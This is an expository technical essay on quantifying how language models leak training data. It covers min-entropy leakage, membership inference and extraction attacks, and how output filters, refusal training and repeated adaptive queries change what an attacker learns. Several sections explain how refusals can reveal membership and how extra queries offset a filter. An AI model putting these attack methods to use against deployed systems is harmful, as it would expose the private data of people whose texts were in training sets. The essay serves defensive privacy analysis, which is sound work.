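# Output filters and training-data leakage from language models: what the data-processing inequality guarantees and where it stops applying

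## What a language model can leak, and how to measure it

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and uses those probabilities to write text. Developers train these models on very large collections of documents, and the models retain parts of some documents almost word for word. People have recovered names, phone numbers and long passages of books just by typing questions and reading the answers. Companies that offer models to the public therefore often place a filter between the model and the user. Part of what a filter can guarantee follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that processing an output further, without new access to the secret behind it, cannot on average give an attacker more information about the secret than the output already held. Applying the theorem to a real filter requires specifying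 what the system includes, what the attacker wants to learn, and how to measure the attacker's success.

### The system and the two attacks

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behavior, to give the training documents as high a probability as possible. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that this objective, taken literally, rewards memorization, because the best possible score goes to a model that can supply the next token (a word or a piece of one) after every opening in the training set. To write, the model repeatedly computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, either at random or by always taking the most likely, and appends it to the text. Picking the token is called sampling. In a deployed system, a filter then passes, alters or withholds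 the result, and a user interface displays what remains, sometimes along with the model's probabilities.

A language model stores memorized training data in its weights. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that if a model has memorized a work, the memorized parts are in the model itself as well as in its outputs. They reject the view that memorization happens only when a hostile user provokes it. An output filter controls only what comes out of the model and does not remove memorized data from the weights.

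One of attackers' two main goals is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. Suppose a clinic trains a model on letters from its patients, and an employer has a copy of one letter. If the employer can establish that the letter was in the training data, it learns that the writer was a patient, even though the model never outputs any of the letter.

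Extraction means recovering training text from a model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and obtained one person's full name, street address, email address, phone number and fax number. The usual laboratory test is more controlled. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 verbatim (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*).

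A measure of leakage must first specify which secret it is about, because a model can be vulnerable to membership inference but resistant to extraction. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a strong membership attack on a 140-million-parameter model and looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack scored as most likely members. Of these, 713 were in the training data. They could extract none of the 713 with meaningful probability; the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

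### Secrets, channels and one guess

The vocabulary for measuring leakage comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) sets it out compactly. The secret, x, is what the attacker wants to learn. The prior, π, gives the probability the attacker assigns to each value of the secret before seeing any output. The channel, C, is a table with a row for each value of the secret and a column for each output the attacker might see. The entry C(x,y) is the probability of output y when the secret is x. After seeing y, the attacker uses Bayes' theorem to turn the prior into a posterior, which gives the revised probabilities for the secret.

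For a language model, the channel has to include all the randomness between the secret and the displayed output, including the other documents in the training set, the order in which training used them, the sampling, and any randomness in the filter. Nobody can write out the channel's full table of probabilities, but the table is still well defined and the theorems still hold.

Success, in this framework, means one correct guess. Before any output appears, the best the attacker can do is name the likeliest value, and the chance of being right is the prior Bayes vulnerability:

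V(π) = max over x of π(x)

After seeing an output, the attacker names the likeliest value under the posterior. Averaging the chance of success over all the outputs that might appear gives the posterior Bayes vulnerability:

V(π,C) = sum over y of [ max over x of π(x) C(x,y) ]

The min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them:

leakage = log2 [ V(π,C) / V(π) ]

One bit of leakage means the output doubles the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, and two bits mean the output quadruples it. The definition assumes an ideal attacker who knows both the prior and the channel, so no real attacker with the same prior can do better on average.

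For example, suppose a model has memorized a phone number, and the secret is its last four digits. The attacker initially considers all 10,000 possibilities equally likely, so the prior vulnerability V(π) is 0.0001. When asked for the number, the system prints the correct digits half the time and refuses the other half. Each of the 10,000 printable numbers adds 0.0001 × 0.5 to the posterior vulnerability, for a total of 0.5. The refusal adds 0.00005, because after a refusal the attacker still has to guess among all 10,000 possibilities. The posterior vulnerability is therefore 0.50005, about 5,000 times the prior vulnerability, and the leakage is 12.3 bits out of a possible 13.3.

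The formula averages the chances of success before taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead can make leakage negative, according to lecture slides from École Polytechnique. Suppose a secret has two values with prior probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Half the time, the output makes the attacker certain of the first value, and the other half it leaves the two values equally likely. The attacker's chance of guessing correctly is 3/4 before seeing the output, and afterwards it is the average of 1 and 1/2, which is also 3/4, so the leakage is zero. With averaged logarithms, the attacker's uncertainty would rise from 0.42 bits before the output to 0.5 bits after it, so the leakage would be negative. The example also shows a weakness in the measure. The outputs depend on the secret, but the leakage is zero because no output gives the attacker a reason to change the guess.

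Leakage depends on the prior, and a system's designer rarely knows what an attacker believes, so the standard remedy is to assume the prior that maximizes leakage. Braun and colleagues proved that the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability is largest when all values of the secret are equally likely, and that it then equals the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel. This holds because each term in the posterior vulnerability is at most the largest prior probability times the largest entry in that column. Dividing by V(π), which is the largest prior probability, bounds the ratio by the sum of column maxima, and a uniform prior reaches that bound. The logarithm of this sum is the maximal leakage, sometimes called min-capacity.

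### Why not Shannon's measure

Shannon's mutual information, the quantity most people who know information theory would expect here, measures how much an output reduces uncertainty about a secret on average. Researchers were settling on it as the standard measure of leakage when Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, showed that it can badly misjudge the risk of a correct guess. Smith's argument uses two short programs that each take a secret number of 8k bits, with every value equally likely. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints only the last k + 1 bits of the secret.

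For a 32-bit secret (k = 4) the figures come out as follows.

| | Prints all or nothing | Prints the last 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 4.17 bits | 5 bits |
| Chance of a correct guess after the output | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 134,217,728 |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 29 bits | 5 bits |

By Shannon's measure the first program is slightly safer than the second, but anyone who runs it has a one-in-eight chance of learning the entire secret. Shannon's measure obscures this risk because it averages the attacker's remaining uncertainty over all runs. The first program leaves 31.8 bits of uncertainty on seven runs out of eight and none on the eighth, for an average of 27.8, while the second leaves 27 bits every time. Larger secrets widen the gap between the programs' odds of a correct guess. In Smith's general formulas, which Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reprints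 for students, the two programs have mutual information of k + 0.169 and k + 1 bits, always less than one bit apart, but the chances of a correct guess are at least 1/8 for the first and 1 in 2^(7k−1) for the second.

Smith's programs are deterministic and language models usually are not, but randomness does not make mutual information a reliable measure of an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. Braun and colleagues compare two random channels, each with three secrets and three outputs. In both, an attacker who initially considers the secrets equally likely raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3. The Shannon capacity (the largest mutual information over all priors) is 1/3 of a bit for one channel and 2/3 of a bit for the other. In the second channel, each output rules out one of the wrong answers, which increases the Shannon capacity but does not help an attacker who has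 only one guess.

Mutual information is still a valid quantity, but its natural uses are in compressing and transmitting data, as Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) observe in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. It does not measure how likely an attacker is to obtain a password or a phone number, which is what a security engineer wants to know.

### Membership inference in bits

In membership inference, the secret has only two values, "in" and "out". *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which kind it received. The coin makes the prior even, so V(π) = 1/2.

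The best strategy is to say "in" whenever the output is more probable in the "in" row of the channel than in the "out" row. Two rates describe how this goes. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Let A be the first minus the second. Since members and non-members are equally common, the chance of a correct answer is half the true-positive rate plus half of one minus the false-positive rate, which simplifies to (1 + A)/2. Dividing by the prior vulnerability of 1/2 gives 1 + A, and so

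leakage = log2(1 + A)

Leakage runs from 0 bits, when the two rows are identical, to 1 bit, when the attacker is always right. Cryptographers call A the advantage. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) shows that the advantage of the best possible attack equals the total variation distance between the two rows, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With only two rows, 1 + A is also the sum of the column maxima, so the leakage at even odds is also the maximal leakage.

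For example, Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack labels a record a member when the model's loss (its error) on that record is low. Given equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time, so A = 0.2 and the classifier leaks at least log2(1.2), or about 0.26 bits, in this game. This is a lower limit because the formula requires the best attack, and a better one may exist.

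Even odds are a useful convention. If only one record in ten is a member, a person who always answers "non-member" is right 90% of the time without looking at the model, as Chatzikokolakis and colleagues remark. At that prior, an output changes the best guess only if it is more than nine times as probable for members as for non-members. A system with A = 0.2 could easily produce no such output, and its min-entropy leakage would then be zero. Accuracy and leakage figures from different priors are therefore not comparable.

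### Averages and the few exposed records

The most serious objection to everything above is that posterior vulnerability is an average, while privacy harms fall on particular people. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. A targeted attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. A diffuse attack is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both attacks have an overall success rate of 50.05%, so they have the same advantage (A = 0.001) and the same leakage (about 0.0014 bits). But the diffuse attack is practically useless, whereas the targeted one severely harms the people it identifies.

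Their experiment shows that the problem is real. On the 1% of records that the loss attack most confidently classified as members, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than a coin flip. On the 1% with the highest loss, which it classified as non-members, it was right every time. Its 60% average accuracy came from identifying non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the loss attack identified no members.

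*Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) defines membership leakage with mutual information, acknowledges that this measure misses outlying records, and suggests using Rényi entropy of order infinity for them, which is the entropy from which min-entropy leakage derives. The change is worthwhile for the reasons Smith gave, but it does not meet the objection on its own, because the 0.0014 bits above is already a min-entropy figure.

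A better reply is to measure leakage separately for each record. Each record has its own two-row channel, one row for models trained with it and one for models trained without it. In the hypothetical case, the leakage is one bit for each user in the exposed 0.1% and zero for the rest, so a designer who reports the worst record will catch the exposure. LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, estimates these two rows directly. The attacker trains many stand-in models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's outputs the target's output resembles. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still treats it as the state of the art at very low false-positive rates for attackers who see only outputs. But LiRA requires a lot of training. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to apply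 it at scale, and even then a record's exposure shifted noticeably with the random seed of the training run.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues express the same idea as a single number, the Bayes security metric. It is computed from the two values of the secret whose rows lie farthest apart, so it measures the risk for the most vulnerable pair. They describe it as a middle way because it takes the worst case over secrets but averages over outputs.

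The other line of reply changes what counts as success. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst specify a gain function g(w,x), which gives the attacker's gain from choosing action w when the secret is x. The prior g-vulnerability is the attacker's largest expected gain before seeing the output. The posterior g-vulnerability is the largest expected gain after seeing it, averaged over outputs. The g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior g-vulnerability. If the gain is 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions describe an attacker who wants only part of the secret, has three tries, or is penalized for mistakes.

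Lecture slides from École Polytechnique show what this adds by comparing Smith's all-or-nothing program, now with a 64-bit secret, to one that always reveals all but the last three bits. Both have a min-entropy leakage of 61 bits. An attacker allowed eight guesses prefers the second program, because the guesses cover every remaining possibility. An attacker who is penalized for a wrong guess and may decline to answer prefers the first, because its output shows whether it has revealed the secret.

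The option to decline also distinguishes the targeted attack from the diffuse one. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and declining 0.9, so that answering is worthwhile only for an attacker who is more than 90% sure. Before seeing anything, the attacker declines and scores 0.9. The diffuse attack never makes the attacker that sure, so the expected gain remains 0.9 and the g-leakage is zero. The targeted attack raises the expected gain to 0.9001, so its g-leakage is positive, but only about 0.00016 bits because just one user in a thousand is exposed. The gain function therefore detects the harm from the targeted attack, but only the record-by-record analysis shows how large that harm is for the exposed users.

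A designer can bound leakage without guessing the attacker's prior or gain function. A theorem nicknamed the "Miracle" in slides from École Polytechnique states that maximal leakage is at least as large as the g-leakage for every prior and every gain function with values between 0 and 1. Issa and colleagues let the attacker seek any function of the secret, including a random one, and ask for the largest factor by which seeing an output can multiply the chance of guessing it. The answer is again maximal leakage, and it stays the same if the attacker may guess several times or needs only an approximate answer. They acknowledge that this measure assumes the designer can tolerate an output that reveals everything, as long as it is sufficiently rare. A designer who cannot accept that needs a measure tied to the output that actually occurred, and such run-conditioned measures behave quite differently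 when a filter is added.

### Three arrangements for holding text back

Developers can try to stop leakage by removing data from a model, which in practice means training a new model without it, or by suppressing content in the outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction and describes suppression as necessarily imperfect. Three forms of suppression matter for the data-processing inequality.

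An output-only filter decides what to display from the queries, the model's outputs and its own randomness, without using the training data. One example is a program that blocks any answer containing something shaped like a phone number. In channel terms, the filter turns the model's output y into a displayed output z according to a second table, which is the same whatever the secret is.

A data-dependent filter consults the training data, for instance by checking each draft answer against an index of the training documents and blocking matches. It can therefore treat the same draft differently depending on the secret. Such a filter blocks a text only if it was in the training set, so whether it blocks the text can itself reveal information about the training data.

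In the third arrangement, the developer trains the model further until it declines certain requests. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, class this separately from filters because it changes the model's behavior by changing its weights, which a filter leaves alone. They also insist that neither is unlearning, a term they would reserve for making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data in question. A model trained to refuse is a new channel, so its outputs are not guaranteed to be a processed version of the earlier model's outputs.

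Commercial chatbots tend to mix these arrangements. The four that Ahmed and colleagues tested combined training inside the model with safeguards around it. A user who is refused usually cannot tell whether the training or a safeguard caused the refusal.

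## One query through a filter that sees only the model's answer

With an output-only filter, the attacker sees the result of two random steps, the model's channel C and then the filter's table F. F has a row for each answer y the model might give and a column for each text z the user might see. Computer scientists call two channels joined this way a cascade. Espinoza and Smith (2012), in *Min-Entropy Leakage of Channels in Cascade*, proved that the min-entropy leakage of a cascade cannot exceed that of its first channel. This is the data-processing inequality for an attacker with one guess, while the classic version concerns mutual information.

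### Why the inequality holds

Take a single query, fixed in advance. Several different answers may lead the filter to display the same text z. To find the probability of z for a given secret, multiply the probability of each answer by the probability that the filter turns that answer into z, and add up the products:

(CF)(x,z) = sum over y of C(x,y) F(y,z)

This is ordinary matrix multiplication, so the channel of the filtered system is the matrix product CF. Its posterior vulnerability is

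V(π,CF) = sum over z of [ max over x of ( sum over y of π(x) C(x,y) F(y,z) ) ]

The maximum here selects one guess for each displayed text, and that guess has to serve for every answer that might lie behind the text. Moving the maximum inside the inner sum allows a separate guess for each answer, which can only raise the total:

V(π,CF) ≤ sum over z and y of F(y,z) × [ max over x of π(x) C(x,y) ]

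Each row of F sums to 1, because the filter always displays something, even if only a refusal or a blank. Summing over z therefore removes F and leaves V(π,C). The prior vulnerability is the same with and without the filter, so the leakage of CF is at most the leakage of C.

There is also a proof without algebra. An attacker who sees the raw answer can run the filter on it and then make the same guess they would have made from the filtered text. Raw access is therefore never worse for the attacker than filtered access. *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) turns this argument into a proof that covers g-leakage for every prior and every gain function.

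Both proofs assume that the filter is output-only, meaning that F(y,z) does not depend on x. Given the model's answer, the filter's output is then statistically independent of the secret. A filter that uses a blocklist compiled from the training documents violates this assumption, even if it never reads those documents while it runs.

The answer y must also include everything the filter reads, which for some filters means the model's probabilities as well as its text. Suppose a model always completes a famous opening line in the same way, but gives the completion a probability above 0.99 only if the text was in its training data. The completion alone leaks nothing about membership. A filter that refuses whenever the probability exceeds 0.99 leaks a full bit, because it refuses only for training texts. The inequality still holds, since a system that displayed the text and its probability would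 leak the same bit. But it does not guarantee that the filtered system leaks no more than one that displays only the text.

### When a filter lowers leakage

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a text t was in the training data and considers the two possibilities equally likely. The attacker sends one query, and the model replies with either t or another text u. The probability that it replies with t is 0.6 if t was in the training data and 0.1 if it was not. The attacker's best strategy is to guess that t was in the training data if the reply is t, and that it was not if the reply is u. This guess is correct with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 before the query, so the leakage is log2(1.5), or about 0.585 bits.

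If a filter replaces t with a visible refusal every time, the refusal appears with probability 0.6 for a training text and 0.1 otherwise, exactly as t did. The filter has only relabeled one output, so the leakage is still 0.585 bits.

A second filter silently replaces t with u half the time. The user now sees t with probability 0.3 if t was a training text and 0.05 if not, and sees u with probability 0.7 or 0.95, respectively. The chance of a correct guess falls to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625, and the leakage falls to log2(1.25), or 0.322 bits. The table adds two more filters.

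| What the filter does with t | Chance of a correct guess | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it | 0.75 | 0.585 bits |
| Always replaces it with a refusal | 0.75 | 0.585 bits |
| Replaces it with a refusal half the time | 0.75 | 0.585 bits |
| Replaces it with u half the time | 0.625 | 0.322 bits |
| Always replaces it with u | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Every row of this table is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a filter leaks no more than the model does, but not that it leaks less. Randomness alone does not reduce leakage. In the third row, the attacker can infer from either a refusal or t that the model produced t. The filters that reduce leakage do so by making cases where the model produced t look like cases where it produced u.

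In the proof, moving the maximum inside the sum leaves the leakage unchanged exactly when, for each displayed text, a single guess is best for all the answers that could have produced it. A filter therefore lowers min-entropy leakage only when it displays the same text for answers that have no best guess in common.

This condition applies only to an attacker who has one guess and cannot decline. Suppose the model has three replies: an exact copy of t (probability 0.4 if t is a training text, 0 otherwise), a copy with one word wrong (0.2 and 0.1), and u (0.4 and 0.9). A filter replaces both kinds of copy with the same refusal. The attacker's best guess after either kind is "in", so the chance of a correct guess is 0.75 with or without the filter. Without the filter, however, an exact copy proves membership, while a refusal makes the attacker only 86% sure. An attacker who scores 0.9 for declining,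 as in the earlier comparison of targeted and diffuse attacks, can expect 0.92 from the unfiltered system by guessing only after an exact copy, but 0.9 from the filtered system, the same as without any query. The filter therefore reduces the g-leakage from 0.032 bits to zero and leaves the min-entropy leakage unchanged.

Mutual information also changes, falling from 0.283 to 0.214 bits. McIver and colleagues prove that if every value of the secret has nonzero prior probability, post-processing strictly lowers mutual information unless it loses no information. Losing no information means that the filter does nothing except relabel answers, split them, or merge those that lead to the same posterior. Such a filter leaves all the usual leakage measures unchanged. Smith's objection to mutual information as a measure of risk still holds, but mutual information is the more sensitive test of whether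 a filter has destroyed any information.

A filter can also lower the average leakage while leaving the most revealing output just as revealing. With the filter that swaps t for u half the time, an attacker sees t half as often, but one who does see it is still 86% sure of membership. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) note in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* that the data-processing inequality holds for the worst possible output as well as for the average, so post-processing never makes the most revealing output more revealing. This is because the posterior after a displayed text is a weighted average of the posteriors after the answers behind it, and an average cannot be more extreme than its most extreme component.

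### The best attacker and the attack someone actually runs

Posterior vulnerability measures the success of the best possible attacker, whereas security teams usually measure the success of a fixed attack. Adding a filter can make a fixed attack more successful without contradicting the theorem.

The unfiltered model in the example never refuses, so an attacker who guesses "in" after a refusal and "out" otherwise always guesses "out" and is right half the time. When the filter replaces t with a refusal, the same attacker is right 75% of the time. The filter has not increased the leakage, because a different attack was already right 75% of the time on the unfiltered model.

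The opposite mistake, concluding that the filter has removed the leak when it hasn't, is more dangerous in practice. An attack that looks for t itself drops from 75% to 50% when the refusals begin, so a tester who ran only this attack would make that mistake. A fair test has to let the attacker adapt to the filter.

The best possible attacker also has unlimited computing time. Smith adopted this worst-case view deliberately, and McIver and colleagues show where it matters. Suppose the secret is a large prime p. One system displays p multiplied by another random prime, slightly longer than p, and another displays p squared. Each output determines p completely, so the two systems leak the same amount by every measure in this theory. A filter could factor the first system's product, keep the smaller prime and square it, so the second system is a post-processing of the first. An ordinary computer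 can quickly recover p from p squared by taking a square root, but factoring a product of two large primes is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. A filter that did the factoring would therefore help a real attacker a great deal.

McIver and colleagues expect a weaker version of the inequality to hold for attackers with limited computing power if the filter is efficient to compute. Commercial filters normally are, because they have to run in a fraction of a second. The weaker version also requires that the attacker can run the filter, or a good imitation of it, themselves. If the filter contains a private classifier that takes a lot of compute to reproduce, a real attacker might learn something from its decisions that they could not have worked out from the raw text. The theorem rules this out only for the ideal attacker.

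### What the filter's own leakage can guarantee

The inequality bounds the filtered system's leakage by the model's leakage, which is hard to measure. A designer might prefer a bound based on the filter, which is much simpler than the model. Espinoza and Smith show that no such bound exists for min-entropy leakage under a given prior, and that a cascade can leak more than its second channel, which here is the filter.

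In the two-reply model, for example, suppose an overcautious filter refuses t every time and u 60% of the time. For the filter's own leakage, the secret is the model's reply. Averaged over both possibilities for the training data, the model replies with t 35% of the time and u 65% of the time. The best guess of the reply is u even after a refusal, because refusals of u make up 39% of all cases and refusals of t make up 35%. The display never changes the best guess, so the filter's min-entropy leakage is zero. Yet the user sees a refusal with probability 0.84 if t was a training text and 0.64 if it was not. This raises the membership attacker's chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.6, so the whole system leaks 0.263 bits.

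The two calculations give different results because they concern different secrets. A refusal is too weak as evidence to reverse a 65% belief about the model's reply, but it is enough to move the odds of membership away from even.

Maximal leakage avoids this gap because it already takes the worst prior. Espinoza and Smith prove that the maximal leakage of a cascade is at most that of either channel. The bound by the second channel follows from the column-maxima formula, because each entry of CF is a weighted average of the entries in the same column of F and so cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example, the maximal leakage is 0.585 bits for the model, 0.485 for the filter and 0.263 for the two together. Issa and colleagues think any good measure of leakage should satisfy both bounds.

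The bound is most useful for filters with few possible displays. No entry in a table of probabilities exceeds 1, so a filter with k possible displays has a maximal leakage of at most log2(k) bits, whatever the model. If a service answers only "yes" or "no", one query leaks at most one bit. An attacker trying to guess the last four digits of a memorized phone number could then at most double the initial 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A chatbot's filter passes most text through unchanged, so it has a huge number of possible displays and its maximal leakage is too large for the bound to offer any protection. For chatbots, the useful bound is usually the one from the model.

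### Comparing any two systems

A developer who replaces one system with another wants the new one to be at least as safe against every attacker, whatever the attacker believes beforehand or wants. This is guaranteed if the new system is equivalent to the old one followed by some post-processing, in which case the new system is said to refine the old one. Espinoza and Smith, in *Channels and the Information Order*, give the example of a system that reveals a person's city and country of birth. A filter that removes the city produces a system that reveals only the country, and no attacker can prefer the filtered system.

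Post-processing is also the only way to obtain such a guarantee. Alvim and colleagues conjectured this but proved only a special case, and McIver and colleagues gave the full proof. The proof starts with the collection of all tables CF that a filter F could produce from a channel C. Choosing at random between two filters is itself a filter, so this collection is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. It also contains its own boundary. If the table D of some other system lies outside the collection, then by a standard result of geometry there is a flat surface (a hyperplane) with D strictly on one side and the whole collection on the other. The direction of that surface assigns a number to each pair of a secret and an output. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, these numbers form a gain function. When all secrets are equally likely, an attacker with this gain function expects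 a larger gain from D than from C.

McIver and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no real attacker has the goal this construction produces. They answer that it is prudent to assume as little as possible about attackers. They add that in the special case proved earlier, the goal can be ordinary, such as learning one property of the secret.

Their own pair of tables shows how ordinary. Suppose the secret is which one of three letters was in the training data.

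| Letter in the training data | Old system: output 1 | Old: output 2 | Old: output 3 | New system: output 1 | New: output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Third | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The min-entropy leakage of the new system never exceeds that of the old one, whatever the prior. If the letters are equally likely, an attacker who wants to name the right letter succeeds 18 times in 36 with the old system and 17 times in 36 with the new. But the new system leaks more to an attacker who wants to know only whether it was the third letter. Answering "no" without looking is right 24 times in 36, and the old system's output does not improve on that. With the new system, answering "no" after output 1 and "yes" after output 2 is right 25 times in 36.

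*An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) points out that the theorem reduces the comparison of two channels to a simple algebraic test of whether some table F of probabilities turns one into the other. Here, solving for F shows that the filter would have to turn the old system's output 1 into the new system's output 1 with probability 13/12. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so no such filter exists.

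Nobody can carry out this test on two language models, because their tables cannot be written out. An output-only filter does not need the test, since the filtered system is CF by construction. Training a model to refuse offers no such assurance. If the new model is not equivalent to some post-processing of the earlier one, it leaks more for at least one combination of prior and goal. It may still leak far less to every attacker the developer has reason to fear, but the developer has to establish that by testing the model.

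## Many queries, each chosen after the last answer

The one-query inequality assumes that the attacker asks one question, chosen in advance. People who attack chatbots ask many questions and choose each one based on earlier answers, which is known as adaptive querying. An output-only filter still can't raise the total leakage, provided that the attacker gets the same number of calls to the model with and without the filter. This holds even though an attacker might learn from a refusal which subject is worth pursuing and then ask better questions.

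### Running the filter privately

Suppose Ada attacks the filtered system with the best possible strategy. Ben has access to the unfiltered model and a copy of the filter, so he can imitate her. He sends her first query to the model, passes the raw answer through the filter, and looks only at the filtered text. Ada's strategy specifies a next query for every text she might see, so Ben sends that query and repeats the process. After the last answer, he makes the guess that Ada would make.

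For each value of the secret, the texts that Ben reads have exactly the same probabilities as the texts that Ada reads. He is therefore right exactly as often as she is. Ben may be able to do better by reading the raw answers, but he can't do worse than this. Let V_n be the highest chance of a correct guess that any strategy achieves with n queries. Then

V_n(filtered) ≤ V_n(unfiltered)

Both attackers start from the same prior, so the same inequality holds for min-entropy leakage.

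The argument still holds if Ada chooses each query after seeing the last answer. The filter can also take earlier exchanges into account, because Ben's copy can keep the same history. The argument therefore covers a filter that becomes stricter after five refusals, or one that ends the conversation. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) gives a formal version for a "person in the middle", constructing a new attacker that runs both the old attacker and the intermediary as components. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) defines the intermediary as a randomized algorithm with memory that passes messages between two parties.

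Both works concern differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, but the imitation also applies to other measures. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) uses it for attackers who try to isolate one person in a dataset. The imitator again succeeds as often as the original attacker, and the proof extends to systems that answer a series of queries.

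### What the comparison has to hold equal

Ben needs to know the filter to copy it. If he doesn't, he can draw one at random from the filters he considers possible, and on average he still matches Ada if she is equally uncertain. This fails if the choice of filter depends on the secret.

As in the one-query case, the inequality compares the best strategies and doesn't cover a fixed script of prompts.

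Ben must also be able to send every query Ada can. If the filtered product accepts long documents and the unfiltered version accepts only short questions, Ada may have a useful query that Ben can't send, and the theorem no longer applies.

Some services call the model several times for each answer they display, so an attacker's question count can understate the number of model calls. In the earlier two-reply model, which produces t with probability 0.6 for a training text and 0.1 otherwise, one raw answer lets the attacker guess correctly 75% of the time. If a service draws three answers and displays the most common one, it displays t with probability 0.648 for a training text and 0.028 otherwise, and the attacker guesses correctly 81% of the time. The displayed answer leaks more than one raw answer, but less than all three raw answers together, which would let the attacker guess correctly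 83% of the time.

The same care applies to a filter that keeps one history for all its users. If the filter starts blocking t after the model has produced t many times for other people, the block conveys information from those calls. Ben would need as many calls as all the users made together to be sure of matching Ada.

### Twenty queries in the running example

The inequality guarantees only that the filtered system leaks no more than the unfiltered system would after the same number of queries, and both amounts grow with the number of queries. The earlier filter, which silently replaces t with u half the time, shows the user t with probability 0.3 if t was a training text and 0.05 if it was not. Suppose the attacker sends the same query 20 times and each answer is an independent draw.

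Each appearance of t multiplies the odds of membership by 0.3/0.05, or 6. Each appearance of u multiplies them by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.737. The odds start at 1, so after k appearances of t they are

odds = 6^k × 0.737^(20−k)

With two appearances the odds are 0.15, and with three they are 1.20. The attacker should therefore guess "in" after three or more appearances and "out" after two or fewer. The attacker then correctly classifies 96.5% of training texts and 92.5% of other texts, an average of 94.5%. The leakage is log2(2 × 0.945), or about 0.92 bits, compared with 0.32 bits for one query to the same system.

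Without the filter, an appearance of t still multiplies the odds by 6, but an appearance of u multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 0.444. The threshold rises to seven appearances of t, and the attacker is right 99.6% of the time. The filter slows the attacker by making t appear less often and making its absence weaker evidence.

| Number of queries | Correct guesses, unfiltered | Correct guesses, filtered |
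|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 75.7% |
| 8 | 95.6% | 84.4% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| 52 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

Within each row, the filtered system leaks less than the unfiltered one, as the theorem requires. But three filtered queries reveal more than one unfiltered query, so a developer who adds this filter and also lets users ask three times as many questions may end up with a product that leaks more than before.

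More answers never reduce the average leakage. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024) point out in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* that this also follows from the data-processing inequality. Dropping the last answer from the record is a form of post-processing, so the shorter record can't leak more than the longer one.

The figures in the table depend on the answers being independent. Suppose instead that the filter flips a coin once to decide whether to replace t, then applies that decision to every answer. The first query leaks as much as before, but after 20 queries the attacker is right only 74.8% of the time. More queries can't raise this above 75%, because half the time the answers contain no information about t. This protection fails if the attacker can get a new coin flip, for instance by opening another account.

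Training introduces a different dependence, because its random choices happen once and repeated queries to the finished model can't average them out. Suppose that a fifth of the training runs that include t fail to memorize it, leaving a model that produces t with probability 0.1, just as if t had been absent. Unlimited raw queries would reveal whether the model's rate is 0.6 or 0.1, but a rate of 0.1 could mean either that t was absent or that the model failed to memorize it. The attacker would identify 80% of members and all non-members, and be right at most 90% of the time. Hayes and colleagues found that a record's exposure does shift with the random seed of the training run.

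### Where the leakage levels off

Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*, worked out what happens as an attacker sees more and more independent outputs of the same channel before making one guess at a fixed secret. Secrets with different rows in the channel matrix eventually become distinguishable, however small the difference, but secrets with identical rows produce every output with the same probability, so no number of observations can separate them.

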